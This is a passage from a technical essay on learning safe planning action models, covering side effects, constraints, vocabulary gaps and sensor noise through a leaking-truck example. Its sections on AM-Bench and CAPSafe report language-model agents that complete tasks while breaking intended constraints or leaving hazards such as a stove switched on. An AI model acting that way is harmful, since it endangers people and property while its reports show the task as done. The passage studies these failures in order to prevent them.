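The researchers then removed that last advantage. In the box task, the agent could learn the penalty from only one feature, whether it was pushing the box. Pushing was harmful on some surfaces and not on others, but the learner had to predict the same penalty for all of them, and the agent became worse at avoiding harm. The same happened in the driving task when the only feature was the car's speed. Feedback therefore cannot make up for missing features that are needed to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. If only one of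 several identical-looking trucks leaks, complaints about oil will lead to a penalty for driving in general, unless the complaints identify the truck and the model can tell the trucks apart.

Feedback helps only if it comes from someone who can perceive the harm, and only if it links the harm to particular actions in states that the model can distinguish. A successful trace contains no judgement about harm.

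Some harms result from many actions together. A few drops of oil leaked on one trip may not matter, but the total from a thousand trips does. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) addresses this kind of harm. The agent learns from complete runs, each labeled with the severity of its side effects. It builds a finite state controller, which moves between a limited number of internal nodes as the run proceeds and predicts the severity at the end. In one example, driving fast through puddles with nobody nearby counts as a mild side effect only if the car does so for more than 25% of the run.

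This saves the designer from adding a counter to every state, but the method still assumes that someone has supplied a vocabulary of true-or-false statements, such as "there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby" and "the speed is high", and a way to evaluate them. The machine's input at each step is which of these statements are true.

Adding a learned penalty to a SAM model does not affect soundness. The augmented model in the 2022 paper has the same states, actions and transitions, and the penalty changes only which plan the agent prefers. But because the task has priority, the agent will still cause the harm if avoiding it would worsen task performance by more than the slack allows. The researchers therefore restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. If the oil could poison a town's drinking water, the plan should be forbidden outright.

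### Can a program invent the missing fluents?

People may not need to choose the fluents, because a program could learn those too. Recent algorithms can do this to a surprising extent. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) presents an algorithm called SIFT that takes as input only sequences of actions, with no states. STRIPS is a standard way of writing classical planning models. SIFT constructs *predicates*, which are fluents with blanks for the objects, such as "*x* is on *y*".

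SIFT forms many guesses and rejects those that conflict with the traces. Each guess is that some unknown fact exists and that only certain actions change it. SIFT also assumes that an effect always changes something, so no action makes a fact true when it is already true. Therefore, if two actions in a row change the same fact, one must make it true and the other false.

In one trace, the truck loads a package at A, moves to C, unloads the package and loads it again. One guess is that some fact about the package changes whenever the truck loads or unloads it. The fact can switch on with the first load, off with the unload and on again with the second load, so SIFT keeps the guess. The fact corresponds to "the package is on the truck", although SIFT does not give it that name. Another guess is that a fact about the package changes only when the truck loads it. Loading would then have to switch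 the fact on twice without anything switching it off in between, so SIFT rejects the guess.

Gösgens and colleagues tested SIFT on 14 versions of standard planning problems. The learned models passed all the checks in 12 of them, with five sequences of random actions for each version, some only tens of actions long. The exceptions were Grid, where a robot opens locked cells with keys, and Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes. Both contain dead ends, in which an action makes part of the problem permanently unreachable. Random sequences tend to get stuck there and then provide little new information. When the researchers added actions for relocking a cell and pulling a box, SIFT learned both problems from sequences of a few hundred actions. Irreversible actions, which an approver has most reason to worry about, can therefore be the hardest for this kind of method to learn from.

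SIFT could recover some hidden conditions. Suppose the log used separate action names for loading heavy and light packages, and for crossing a bridge and driving on an ordinary road. SIFT could then construct a fact about the truck that changes when it loads or unloads a heavy package. If that fact was false before every bridge crossing, its negation would become a precondition of crossing. If the log used the same names for heavy and light packages, SIFT could not find the distinction because the sequences would not contain it.

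The oil, however, is missing from the model SIFT learns, even though it is on the road. SIFT tests for a fact about a place that changes when a truck arrives there. If a truck arrives at C, leaves and arrives again, that fact would have to become true twice without becoming false in between, so SIFT rejects it.

A better algorithm would not solve this. Suppose two worlds differ only in that the truck leaks oil in one of them, and the oil never affects which actions are possible. Both worlds then allow the same sequences of actions, so an algorithm that receives only those sequences has to give the same answer for both. If that answer included a predicate for oil, it would include one for the world without a leak too.

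The standard of success in this research has the same limit. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* counts two models as equivalent if they accept and reject the same sequences of actions. Its algorithms learned correct models for every problem tested, and the version that observes no states did so even though its input contained, on average, only 55% of the objects named in the original actions. The researchers checked each model on 24 possible and 24 impossible sequences. A model can score perfectly on this test however much damage the actions do, as long as the damage doesn't change which sequences are possible.

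Harm can leave evidence in the action sequences if people respond to it. Suppose a crew cleans up the oil after every visit, and the log records the cleaning as an action. Arrivals and cleanings then alternate, so SIFT can learn a fluent that arriving makes true and cleaning makes false. The resulting model requires a cleaning before the next arrival. This happens to be a good rule, but it encodes the crew's habit as if it were a physical necessity. A single trace with two arrivals and no cleaning between them, perhaps from a day when the crew was away, would remove the rule.

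### What states and images add

Traces usually contain states, which makes learning easier. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) describes an algorithm that can learn a sliding-tile puzzle from the positions of the tiles and moves labelled only "up", "down", "left" and "right". It infers from the positions which tile moves and where. Later algorithms combine this with SIFT's method, taking some predicates from observation and inventing others. In a delivery problem, one such algorithm was given the agent's position and a map of neighbouring cells, and it invented the predicates for where each package is and whether the agent is holding it.

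The additional evidence covers only the facts that someone chose to observe. A complete record of every truck's position is no more informative about oil than the action sequences were. If the recorded states include "there is oil at C", oil is already a fluent, and a SAM learner can add the effect after one trace in which a truck arrives at a clean place and leaves it oily.

Images are more promising because a photograph may contain things that nobody thought to list. Gösgens and colleagues describe an earlier system, LATPLAN, that learns from pictures of states. It learns to convert each picture into a code and to predict the next code after an action. An oil stain in view could affect the code, and then the leaking and sealed trucks would no longer produce identical data.

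But a camera on the roof may not show the road underneath the truck, and no ordinary camera shows noise or most gases. The code might also leave out a small stain. Even if part of the code corresponds to oil, it has no label and no information that oil is bad, so someone would still have to find that part and decide that it matters. Models learned this way are also hard for people to interpret and do not transfer to problems with a different set of states.

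### Looking for what is missing

Failed runs, which a SAM learner does not use, can help an approver find hidden conditions. If an action succeeded in one run and failed in another from the same recorded state, either the fluents omit something relevant or some other premise is false. The same is true if the action succeeded both times but with different results. Finding no such pair is reassuring only if the omitted facts varied between runs. If every package was light, for example, even thousands of matching runs provide no evidence about heavy ones.

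Comparing traces will not reveal the oil, so the search for unmodeled side effects has to use other sources. Cleaners, maintenance staff and neighbours may know about damage that never interrupted a delivery, and complaints and repair bills may record it. It also helps to go through the actions one at a time and ask what each one touches, heats, wears out or leaves behind.

When the search finds something the fluents leave out, one remedy is to add a fluent, which requires more traces. Limiting how people use the system can be simpler. If operators use a weighbridge to turn away every load heavier than the heaviest one in the traces, the situation in which the bridge collapsed can't recur, and weight is no longer a reason to doubt the learned rule.

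Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest addressing side effects by changing the environment instead of the agent. A person examines sample runs, chooses a modest change such as moving a table or removing a rug, and lets the agent plan again. The change can prevent side effects that no plan could have avoided. The person must know about the harm, though the agent needs no information about it. The change also must not invalidate the learned rules. A tray under the truck catches the oil without affecting any fluent, but a barrier that protects the stream by closing the road would make Move fail.

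## Checking the goal and constraints for permitted harm

Suppose designers add a fluent for oil at each place to the leaking truck's model, and the traces record its value correctly. The learned rule for Move then includes the oil, so the model correctly predicts that the truck leaks oil at each place it enters.

The truck has to take a package from A to C, but no road connects them directly. It can drive through W, a wetland full of wildlife, in two moves, or through B and D in three. The goal is "the package is at C". A planner that looks for short plans will choose the route through W.

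As with the truck parked across the ambulance entrance, the harm is visible in the predicted states, which include "there is oil at W". The plan is still sound, because the goal doesn't mention W.

As with the heavy load on the bridge, the learner's caution would protect the wetland only by luck, because that would require a fluent that records which places are wildlife areas and traces that never enter one.

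### Why a constraint on the plan holds in the world

One objection to SAM learning is that its "safe" action models can permit harm. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* justifies the word "safe" partly on the grounds that such a model lets people enforce more conventional kinds of safety during planning, with an assurance that these will also hold during execution.

The reply is correct, and it follows from the proof of the soundness theorem. Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the states that the learned model predicts for a plan, and $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n$ the states that actually occur, both described by the fluents. The proof shows that these two sequences are identical if the theorem's premises hold. Now let $C$ be any test that takes a sequence of states and returns "respected" or "violated". Identical sequences give identical results:

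$$C(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n) = C(t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

The argument holds whatever $C$ tests. $C$ can forbid oil at W, require the truck to return to its depot, or limit how many places the truck fouls. If the planner verifies that $C$ holds in the predicted states, $C$ also holds in the real ones.

A guarantee that plans reach their goals would not be enough for this. If a model omitted the oil but was otherwise correct, all its plans for delivering packages would still work. But a planner constrained never to put oil at W would accept the route through the wetland, because the model would predict that W stays clean.

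A learner that only fits its traces could leave the oil effect out of its rule for Move if every place in the traces was already oily, because the rule would still be consistent with all of them. This is one form of the weakness that Juba and colleagues see in merely consistent models. A SAM learner avoids the wrong prediction as it did with the headlights, by keeping "there is oil at the destination" as a precondition, so its model doesn't allow the truck to enter a clean W.

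Someone still has to write the constraint, which the SAM literature can obscure. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type, and claims that a safe action model would never permit the treatment for them. Under the paper's definition of safety, that is true only while the traces contain too little information about such patients. Once the traces clearly show that the rare blood type leads to the reaction, the learned model permits the treatment and correctly predicts both the cure and the reaction. The real action model does the same, and it is safe by definition. Protecting the patient requires a constraint that no treatment may cause an allergic reaction.

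### Constraints that override the goal and constraints that yield to it

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint for this purpose. A *dont-disturb* constraint protects a condition throughout the plan, and a *restore* constraint requires the agent to have put things back by the end. With $G$ for the goal and $s \models C$ meaning that condition $C$ is true in state $s$, their definitions are:

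$$\text{dont-disturb}(C):\quad s_0 \models C \;\Rightarrow\; s_i \models C \text{ for every } i$$

$$\text{restore}(C):\quad s_0 \models C \;\Rightarrow\; \big(s_n \models C \;\text{ or }\; G \text{ requires } C \text{ to be false}\big)$$

If the condition contains a blank, such as "there is no oil at *x*", the constraint applies to each object separately.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal. If the truck can reach C only through W, and the constraint protects W from oil, the planner should refuse the delivery. A restore constraint, however, gives way to the goal. Weld and Etzioni's example is a software agent that has to decompress files to do its work and should compress them again afterwards. If the agent can carry out an order only by leaving one file uncompressed, they want it to do so.

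Both constraints concern only new violations. If a user wants all his files protected from readers and one was readable from the start, the agent need not protect it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other. However, past damage removes the protection. If there is already oil at W from last week's delivery, the constraint permits another trip, and a true-or-false fluent cannot record that the truck has made the pollution worse.

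The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. If an effect would violate a dont-disturb constraint, the planner has four options. The table shows them for Weld and Etzioni's example of deleting a file that has no backup, and for driving into W.

| Option | When it is available | Deleting the file | Driving into W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the file exists | Available if W was already oily |
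| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the file | Close the valve first, if the truck leaks only when it is open |
| Evade | The constraint accepts an alternative that the planner can bring about | Copy the file to tape first | Lay an absorbent mat first, if the constraint accepts "clean or covered" |
| Refuse | Always | Free disk space in some other way | Drive through B and D |

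For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan for the goal without regard to tidiness, and in a second phase adds actions that clean up. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it skips it and tries the next. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this can leave a mess that a different first plan would have avoided. In the truck example, suppose "there is no oil at W" is a restore constraint and no action removes oil. The planner chooses the short route in the first phase, cannot clean W in the second, and leaves the oil there without going back to try the road through B and D.

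They expected this to be rare because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, but an approver can't assume that most actions in a wetland are. If the agent has no action that undoes a harm, the condition belongs under dont-disturb.

### Restricting the states a plan passes through

An *avoid condition* is a formula that must be false in every state of the plan, including the first. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies how planners can handle such formulas efficiently. The avoid condition "there is oil at W" rules out the short route. Unlike a dont-disturb constraint, it also rules out every other plan if W is oily at the start.

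The simplest way to enforce an avoid condition is to add its negation to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. The plans for the altered problem are then exactly the plans for the original one that respect the condition. A learned model stays sound after this change because an extra precondition only removes states in which the model allows an action, and its predictions in the remaining states don't change. Adding a precondition by hand therefore doesn't require new evidence the way deleting one does.

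Steinmetz and colleagues found that this method is often slow. In one of their alternatives, the planner detects states from which it can no longer avoid the forbidden condition. For example, if the truck turns into a one-way road that leads only to W, every route to the goal goes through the wetland, so the planner can abandon the plan at the turning, before it reaches a state with oil at W. Their methods do particularly well at proving that no plan satisfies both the goal and the avoid condition.

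With a conservatively learned model, such a proof may mean only that nobody has recorded the right trace. A few more traces might make another route available, which is worth checking before anyone relaxes the constraint to allow the delivery.

Some requirements concern the order of events. For example, a chemistry robot may have to switch on a fume cupboard before it starts a hazardous reaction inside. *Temporal constraints* express such requirements with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, build these constraints into the actions that a robot's planner uses. For each constraint, a small automaton tracks how much of it the plan has met so far. The starting state contains a token called *Valid*, which the goal requires. An action that breaks a constraint beyond repair deletes the token, and no action can put it back, so the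 planner can discard that line of search immediately. Every plan it returns satisfies all the constraints in the model, and if the model is sound, the real execution satisfies them too.

The four kinds of constraint differ in ways that matter to whoever writes them:

| Constraint | When it applies | If something already violates it at the start | If it conflicts with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dont-disturb | After every action | The planner may leave it as it is | No plan |
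| Restore | At the end | The planner may leave it as it is | The goal wins |
| Avoid condition | In every state | No plan | No plan |
| Temporal constraint | Over the whole sequence | Depends on the formula | No plan |

All four depend on how finely the model divides up time, because the theorem covers only the states before and after each action. In one of Zaman and Neary's examples, a robot arm has to move two blocks from one tray to another. Without constraints, the planner returns a valid plan in which the arm carries the blocks straight through a marked danger region and moves them in the wrong order. If an action model records only which tray each block is on, no state has a block in the region, so checking a constraint in each state cannot detect the crossing. Similarly, if Move from A to C is a single action on a road through the wetland, the constraint "the truck is never at W" holds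 in every recorded state even though the truck drives across W.

### Planning for the fewest side effects

Constraints require somebody to think of each harm in advance. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, look for ways to reduce harm without a list of forbidden conditions. They compare three quantities that a planner could minimize:

- the number of fluents that the plan changes although the goal doesn't ask for it;
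- the number of goals that other agents could have achieved before the plan and can't afterwards;
- the number of plans belonging to other agents that no longer work, even if those agents could still reach their goals in some other way.

Their main example also involves a truck that leaks oil. The truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory, and it contaminates every cell it touches, so animals can no longer enter those cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three. But the truck can clean up to three cells. If it cleans the right ones on the way, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, and only the wood is cut off.

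However, the raccoon has to take a different path from the one it had planned, so by the third measure this route disrupts two of the animals' three plans. A planner that minimized disrupted plans found a route that disrupts only one.

Klassen and colleagues compute such plans by turning side effects into costs. To minimize changed fluents, they add a special action that ends the task once the truck has reached its goal. The planner must then mark each of the other fluents as changed or unchanged. Marking a fluent as changed has a cost of 1 and marking it as unchanged has a cost of 0, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects. To preserve other agents' goals, the planner copies the final state and lets each agent in turn try to reach its goals from there, resetting the state after each attempt. Each goal the planner gives up on adds a cost. If that cost equals the probability that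 the next agent will want the goal, the lowest-cost plan has the best chance of not getting in that agent's way.

They tested the methods on the wildlife example and nine problems adapted from planning competitions, in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles and hoists store crates. Together, the ten problems contain 27 goals and 52 plans of other agents. Adding up the published results for each problem gives these totals:

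| What the planner minimized | Changed fluents | Disrupted plans (of 52) | Blocked goals (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects (standard planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Disrupted plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

The researchers treat these experiments as a proof of concept and warn that the numbers depend heavily on the details of each problem. In seven of the ten problems, the standard plan blocked no goals to begin with. Still, the results show that the choice of measure matters, and that a planner can often protect other agents if someone supplies their goals.

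### When the fewest changes are the wrong ones

Minimizing changed fluents is the easiest method to apply because it needs no information about other agents, but it gives the wrong answer for the delivery from A to C. The route through the wetland puts oil at W and C, while the other route puts it at B, D and C. Everything else ends up the same, so the planner selects the wetland route, since one oily wetland is a smaller change than two oily road junctions.

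The experiments contain similar failures. In the wildlife example, minimizing changes reduced the number of changed fluents from 17 to 13, but the animals still couldn't reach any of their three goals. In one of the tile-painting problems, it reduced the number of changed fluents from six to two but raised the number of blocked goals from zero to one. Klassen and colleagues don't trace the cause, but the rules of the problem suggest a possible one. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* describes a domain in which no robot can stand on a painted tile, so changing a single fluent can shut another robot out of part of the floor.

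Counting changes also treats repairs as side effects. If W is already oily and the truck cleans it on the way, the cleaning adds to the count. Weights can correct individual cases, for example by making a broken vase count more than a moved chair, but somebody has to choose a weight for each fluent.

Preserving other agents' goals avoids some of these problems, but it also has limits. Klassen and colleagues' method accounts only for what others can do immediately after the plan ends, and it assumes that nobody else acts while the plan is running. They also warn that a robot protecting listed goals might do more damage to unlisted ones. If the list includes only the goals of drivers who use B and D, the method will send the truck through the wetland.

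The planner also needs a model of what the other agents can do. If it has learned that model conservatively, soundness guarantees that any way the model contains for the raccoon to reach the fountain after the truck has passed really exists, but the raccoon may also have a path that the traces never showed. The planner may therefore overestimate, but not underestimate, how many of the listed goals it blocks. The exception is a goal that the model wrongly treats as impossible from the start. Klassen and colleagues' method requires such goals to be removed from the list beforehand, so the planner is free to block them.

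Minimizing side effects also took at least ten times as long as standard planning, which took about half a second per problem. When the researchers added two irrelevant copies of every object except the hoists to one storage problem, preparation time rose from about 1 second to 50, and the time to find the plan with the fewest changed fluents rose from 7 seconds to over 160. A more detailed vocabulary reveals more side effects, but it can make minimizing them much slower.

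### Goals written by people who did not write the vocabulary

When engineers write an action model by hand, they usually write the goals too, and they tend to model only the effects that matter for those goals. When the model is learned, people write the goals separately. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that people will therefore leave more out of their goals, and describe six ways this can happen.

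Soundness rules out one of them, in which the model wrongly shows a side effect to be impossible and the user relies on that. Another, in which no fluent can express the side effect, is a failure of the vocabulary. The other four can all occur with a sound model that records the oil:

- The user doesn't know that the truck leaks, and so never thinks of oil.
- The user knows about the leak but not that the model has a fluent for oil, and so doesn't know how to write the constraint.
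- The user misunderstands the fluent. "There is oil at W" might be true only above some quantity that a sensor can detect, so a plan could respect the constraint and still leave a film of oil on the water.
- The user expects the planner to have common sense, as a human driver would, and thinks it unnecessary to mention that trucks should keep out of wetlands.

Klassen and colleagues expect the last of these to become more common as untrained people start using planners, especially if software translates their ordinary-language requests into goals.

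They also note that a learned model may have a very large vocabulary, including fluents unrelated to the task. A planner could use these fluents to find side effects that the user never considered, then minimize them or ask the user which changes are acceptable. It could also offer several different plans and let the user choose. A person who knows the area might reject the route through the wetland even if the model has no fluent for oil.

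This is a position paper with no experiments, and the authors note that people handcrafted the domains in their earlier tests to include the relevant fluents. A SAM learner meets one of their recommendations, that learning algorithms should find more of an action's effects than a particular task needs. Its guarantee covers every fluent it is given, so it cannot ignore an action's effect on oil just because the task is about packages, but it does not add fluents that are missing from its vocabulary.

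A program can already list, for an approver to read, every fluent that changes at any point in the plan. For the route through W, the list includes "there is oil at W: false, then true". If the premises hold, the list is accurate and complete for the fluents in the model. An approver who had not thought to write a constraint about oil may recognize the problem when reading the list.

A missing constraint is hard to notice because the task still gets done. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out computer tasks. It created versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, background information or constraints were ambiguous or missing, and ran each version on 20 combinations of model and supporting software. Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints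 reduced it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

Part of that drop is due to the benchmark's design, which gave the agents tools that broke the rules and sometimes withheld the rules it judged them by. A classical planner is in the same position when its user leaves out a constraint. Letting the agent ask questions may not prevent many of these violations. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents asked would let them complete many unfinished tasks but would leave most of the constraint violations.

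### How often successful plans are unsafe

The best recent measurements of the gap between success and safety also come from tests of language models. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to plan household tasks such as boiling a potato or making breakfast. The benchmark has 243 task instances, with an average of 12 potential hazards each. Some hazards arise during the task, such as a metal spoon in a microwave that the robot is about to switch on, and others remain afterwards, such as a stove left on.

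The setting resembles classical planning. Each model received a complete written description of the scene, so it didn't have to interpret images or infer hidden facts. A simulator then executed the model's plan using fixed preconditions and effects, and counted it as successful if the final state matched the goal. A separate program checked for hazards before each action and at the end. At least one safe plan existed for every task.

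In the basic condition, the models saw two examples of successful plans from hazard-free scenes and received no safety instructions. The researchers then tried adding examples of plans that avoid hazards, written safety guidelines, or a step in which the model reviewed and revised its own plan. The last column gives each model's best result under any condition.

| Model | Successful, basic condition | Successful and safe, basic condition | Successful and safe, best condition |
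|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 93.4% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.1% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 82.3% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 16.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5% | 16.1% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.0% | 11.9% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.4% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

In the basic condition, more than 60% of Gemini-3-pro's successful plans involved at least one hazard. When asked about dangers directly in a separate test, the model identified 99.2% of unsafe single actions, but it failed when it had to plan a long task and attend to the hazards as well. After it reviewed its own plans, 62% of its remaining unsafe runs were unsafe only because of what it left behind, such as an appliance that was still on. Restore constraints exist to prevent this sort of harm, which a goal like "there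 is a boiled potato on the plate" does not rule out.

The researchers added the hazards on purpose, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so these percentages don't predict how often a classical planner with a learned action model would cause harm. Newer language models may do better. A classical planner without constraints might do better or worse than any of them, depending on whether the shortest plan is dangerous.

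Constraints would change the comparison, because the hazards in CAPSafe follow explicit rules. The researchers defined 41 causes of hazard, each consisting of an action, the types of object involved and the properties that make the combination dangerous. Someone could write each rule as a constraint on the plan. A sufficiently thorough planner would then find a safe plan for every task, and if the action model were sound, executing that plan would avoid all 41 causes. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their list may omit rare hazards, which these constraints would not prevent.

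## Checking the recorded states for observation errors

In the last two actions of the first truck trace, the truck drives to C with the package on board and unloads it there. Suppose the load sensor cuts out for a moment between these two actions, so the recording shows no package on the truck just before Unload. Every other value in the trace is correct.

The learner applies its rule for absent literals and deletes "the package is on the truck" from the preconditions of Unload, although the real action needs it. Correct traces cannot undo this, because the learner never restores a precondition. After this trace and one correct one, the lifted rule for Unload requires only that the truck is at the place and that the package is not there yet.

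Suppose the truck and the package are both at A, and the goal is to have the package at C. The shortest plan that works is Load, Move, Unload. The faulty model also allows a two-action plan in which the truck drives to C empty and "unloads" a package that is still at A. A planner that looks for short plans will choose this one, since ignoring a real precondition usually saves the actions needed to achieve it. One false reading among thousands of correct ones can thus determine which plan the planner returns.

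### More data can make the model less safe

When the recordings are correct, extra traces can only help, but if they contain errors, each extra trace is another chance for the learner to drop a real precondition.

Let $q$ be the probability that a recorded value is wrong, and assume that errors occur independently. A real precondition is always true before a successful action, so the learner keeps it after one use with probability $1-q$. The probability that it survives $n$ uses is

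$$(1-q)^n$$

| Recorded uses of the action | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 324 | 4% | 72% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |

The row for 324 uses is there because Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 traces are enough for approximate completeness in the truck example if $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. If each trace contains one Unload and 1% of the readings are wrong, a learner that uses all 324 traces has about a 4% chance of keeping any given precondition of Unload. At that error rate, using enough data to guarantee approximate completeness would almost certainly make the model unsound.

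These figures are for a single precondition. The three truck actions have five real preconditions in total, so at an error rate of 1% the chance of keeping all five after 100 uses of each action is $0.99^{500}$, or under 1%.

Real errors are often not independent. If a sensor fails for a whole day and works for the rest of the year, its errors are concentrated in a few traces, and the learner is more likely to keep a precondition than the formula implies. But if a crane arm blocks the camera every time the truck is about to unload, the learner loses the precondition the first time the truck unloads, even if the camera is right 99.9% of the time otherwise. The error rate that matters is the one for a particular fluent just before a particular action, which an average over the whole recording can hide.

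### What each kind of error does

Some false readings are much worse than others. The table shows what a single one does to the rule for Unload at C.

| The fact | False reading just before Unload | False reading just after Unload |
|---|---|---|
| Unload needs it and leaves it true ("the truck is at C") | Deletes a real precondition and invents an effect | Invents an effect |
| Unload needs it and makes it false ("the package is on the truck") | Deletes a real precondition | Hides a real effect |
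| Unload makes it true ("the package is at C") | Costs plans at most | Hides a real effect |
| Unload neither needs nor changes it ("the headlights are on") | Invents an effect | Invents an effect |

A hidden effect makes predictions wrong only until the learner processes a correct recording of the same change, because the learner adds every effect it observes. Deleted preconditions and invented effects are permanent. They can also combine, as in the top left cell, where the rule would let the truck unload at C from anywhere and predict that the truck is at C afterwards.

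One kind of false reading makes a fact look already true before the action, which only rules out some valid plans. For example, if the sensor wrongly shows the package at C before Unload, the learner records no change and keeps "the package is at C" as a possible precondition. The next correct trace removes that precondition.

Other errors do not affect soundness. If the headlight sensor is wrong both before and after Unload, no change appears in the recording, and the learner at worst keeps a requirement it could have dropped. A lifted learner also ignores errors about objects that are not parameters of the action.

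This last point can hide a problem, because each recorded state follows one action and precedes another. When the load sensor cut out, the package also seemed to disappear during the drive from B to C. A grounded learner would list the disappearance as an effect of that drive, which someone might notice. The lifted rule for Move cannot mention the package, so the lifted learner deletes the precondition of Unload and leaves no other sign of the error.

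A sensor that is always wrong in the same way produces no sign of error either. Suppose the oil sensor at the wetland W is broken and always shows clean ground. The learned model will predict that W stays clean when the truck drives through it, and the prediction will match every recording. A planner with the constraint "there must be no oil at W" will therefore accept a route through W. In a sense the theorem still holds, but for the fluent "the sensor at W shows oil", so the constraint only guarantees that the sensor reading stays clean, whether or not there is oil at W.

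### Requiring more than one absence

The obvious repair is to stop relying on single readings. Suppose the learner deletes a precondition only if it was absent before at least six of 100 recorded uses. With an error rate of 1%, the number of false absences of a real precondition follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of losing it is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{100-k} \approx 0.05\%$$

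The basic rule would lose the same precondition 63% of the time. More traces make the learner safer again if the threshold grows in proportion to the data. With 1,000 uses, the chance of losing a real precondition is negligible at a threshold of 60 but over 90% at the old threshold of six, because ten false absences are normal in that many uses.

The repaired learner also ignores real exceptions. Suppose a gate was actually closed before three of 100 recorded moves, and the truck got through anyway because the gate is on a side road. Any one of those three moves proves that the gate need not be open, and the basic learner would drop the requirement after the first. The repaired learner will usually keep it and rule out moves that would have worked.

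The learner needs a threshold for effects too, since false readings also add effects that aren't real, but one count can reach its threshold when the other doesn't. In the earlier example, every move switches the headlights on. Suppose they were off before exactly six moves, and after one of these the sensor wrongly showed them as still off. The learner counts six absences, enough to delete the precondition that the headlights are on, but only five changes, too few to list the effect. The soundness proof assumed that any missing effect would remain as a precondition, which is false here. The model will therefore wrongly predict that a truck can drive with its headlights off.

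The most serious weakness is that choosing the threshold requires knowing the error rate. The threshold of six suits a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of losing a given precondition rises from 0.05% to 1.5%, and if it is 5%, the chance is 38%. Even at an error rate of 1%, a model with 1,000 real preconditions has about a 40% chance of losing at least one.

### When nobody knows the error rates

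In a brief discussion of noise at the end of their paper, Juba and colleagues say they believe that SAM learning can be extended to independent random errors if every fluent has the same error rate or if the rate for each fluent is known. The learned model would then be guaranteed sound only with high probability, because any combination of false readings could occur, however improbable.

They are more pessimistic about unknown error rates that differ between fluents. If the environment also involves chance, they write, learning a safe model seems impossible, even when some fixed rules would be adequate for planning. No amount of computing power or data would help, because the recordings don't contain the necessary information.

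The argument relies on Goldman and Sloane's *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (1992; journal version 1995). They studied programs that learn a list of conditions from examples, where the learned rule applies only if all the conditions hold, as with an action's preconditions. If random errors affect every condition at the same rate, and that rate is below one half, an algorithm can learn the list without knowing the rate. If each condition has its own unknown error rate, random errors are nearly as harmful as errors chosen by an adversary.

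A counterexample of this kind needs only two possible worlds. Suppose fluents record whether the truck's wheels are locked and whether a lamp is lit.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Unload really needs | Locked wheels | A lit lamp |
| Wheels before a successful Unload | Always locked | Unlocked 5% of the time, by chance |
| Lamp before a successful Unload | Out 5% of the time, by chance | Always lit |
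| Wheel sensor | Wrong 5% of the time | Always right |
| Lamp sensor | Always right | Wrong 5% of the time |
| What the recordings show | Each fact absent 5% of the time, independently | Each fact absent 5% of the time, independently |

The recordings from the two worlds have the same statistics, so an algorithm that receives only the recordings cannot determine which world produced them. A rule without the wheel requirement is unsound in World 1, and a rule without the lamp requirement is unsound in World 2. As Juba and colleagues put it, a fluent corrupted by noise looks the same as one that is merely correlated with it.

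A learner could stay sound in both worlds by keeping both requirements, but its model would then needlessly forbid unloading one time in 20. With 20 such irrelevant requirements, all of them would be met at once only 36% of the time. So a learner can guarantee soundness alone, but when the error rates are unknown, it cannot also come as close to completeness as it likes.

The original learning problem has an exact limit. If a learned rule may be wrong in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, no algorithm can succeed once the unknown error rates exceed $2\epsilon$. For example, if two candidate rules disagree in 10% of cases but fit the data equally well, any rule the algorithm returns must be wrong in at least 5% of cases under one of them.

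In the example, a learner can't separate the two worlds if the lamp flickers randomly by itself. If only the agent's actions could change the lamp, a lamp that was really out would also be out in the next recorded state, whereas an isolated sensor error would disappear. The learner could then use this difference to tell the two worlds apart.

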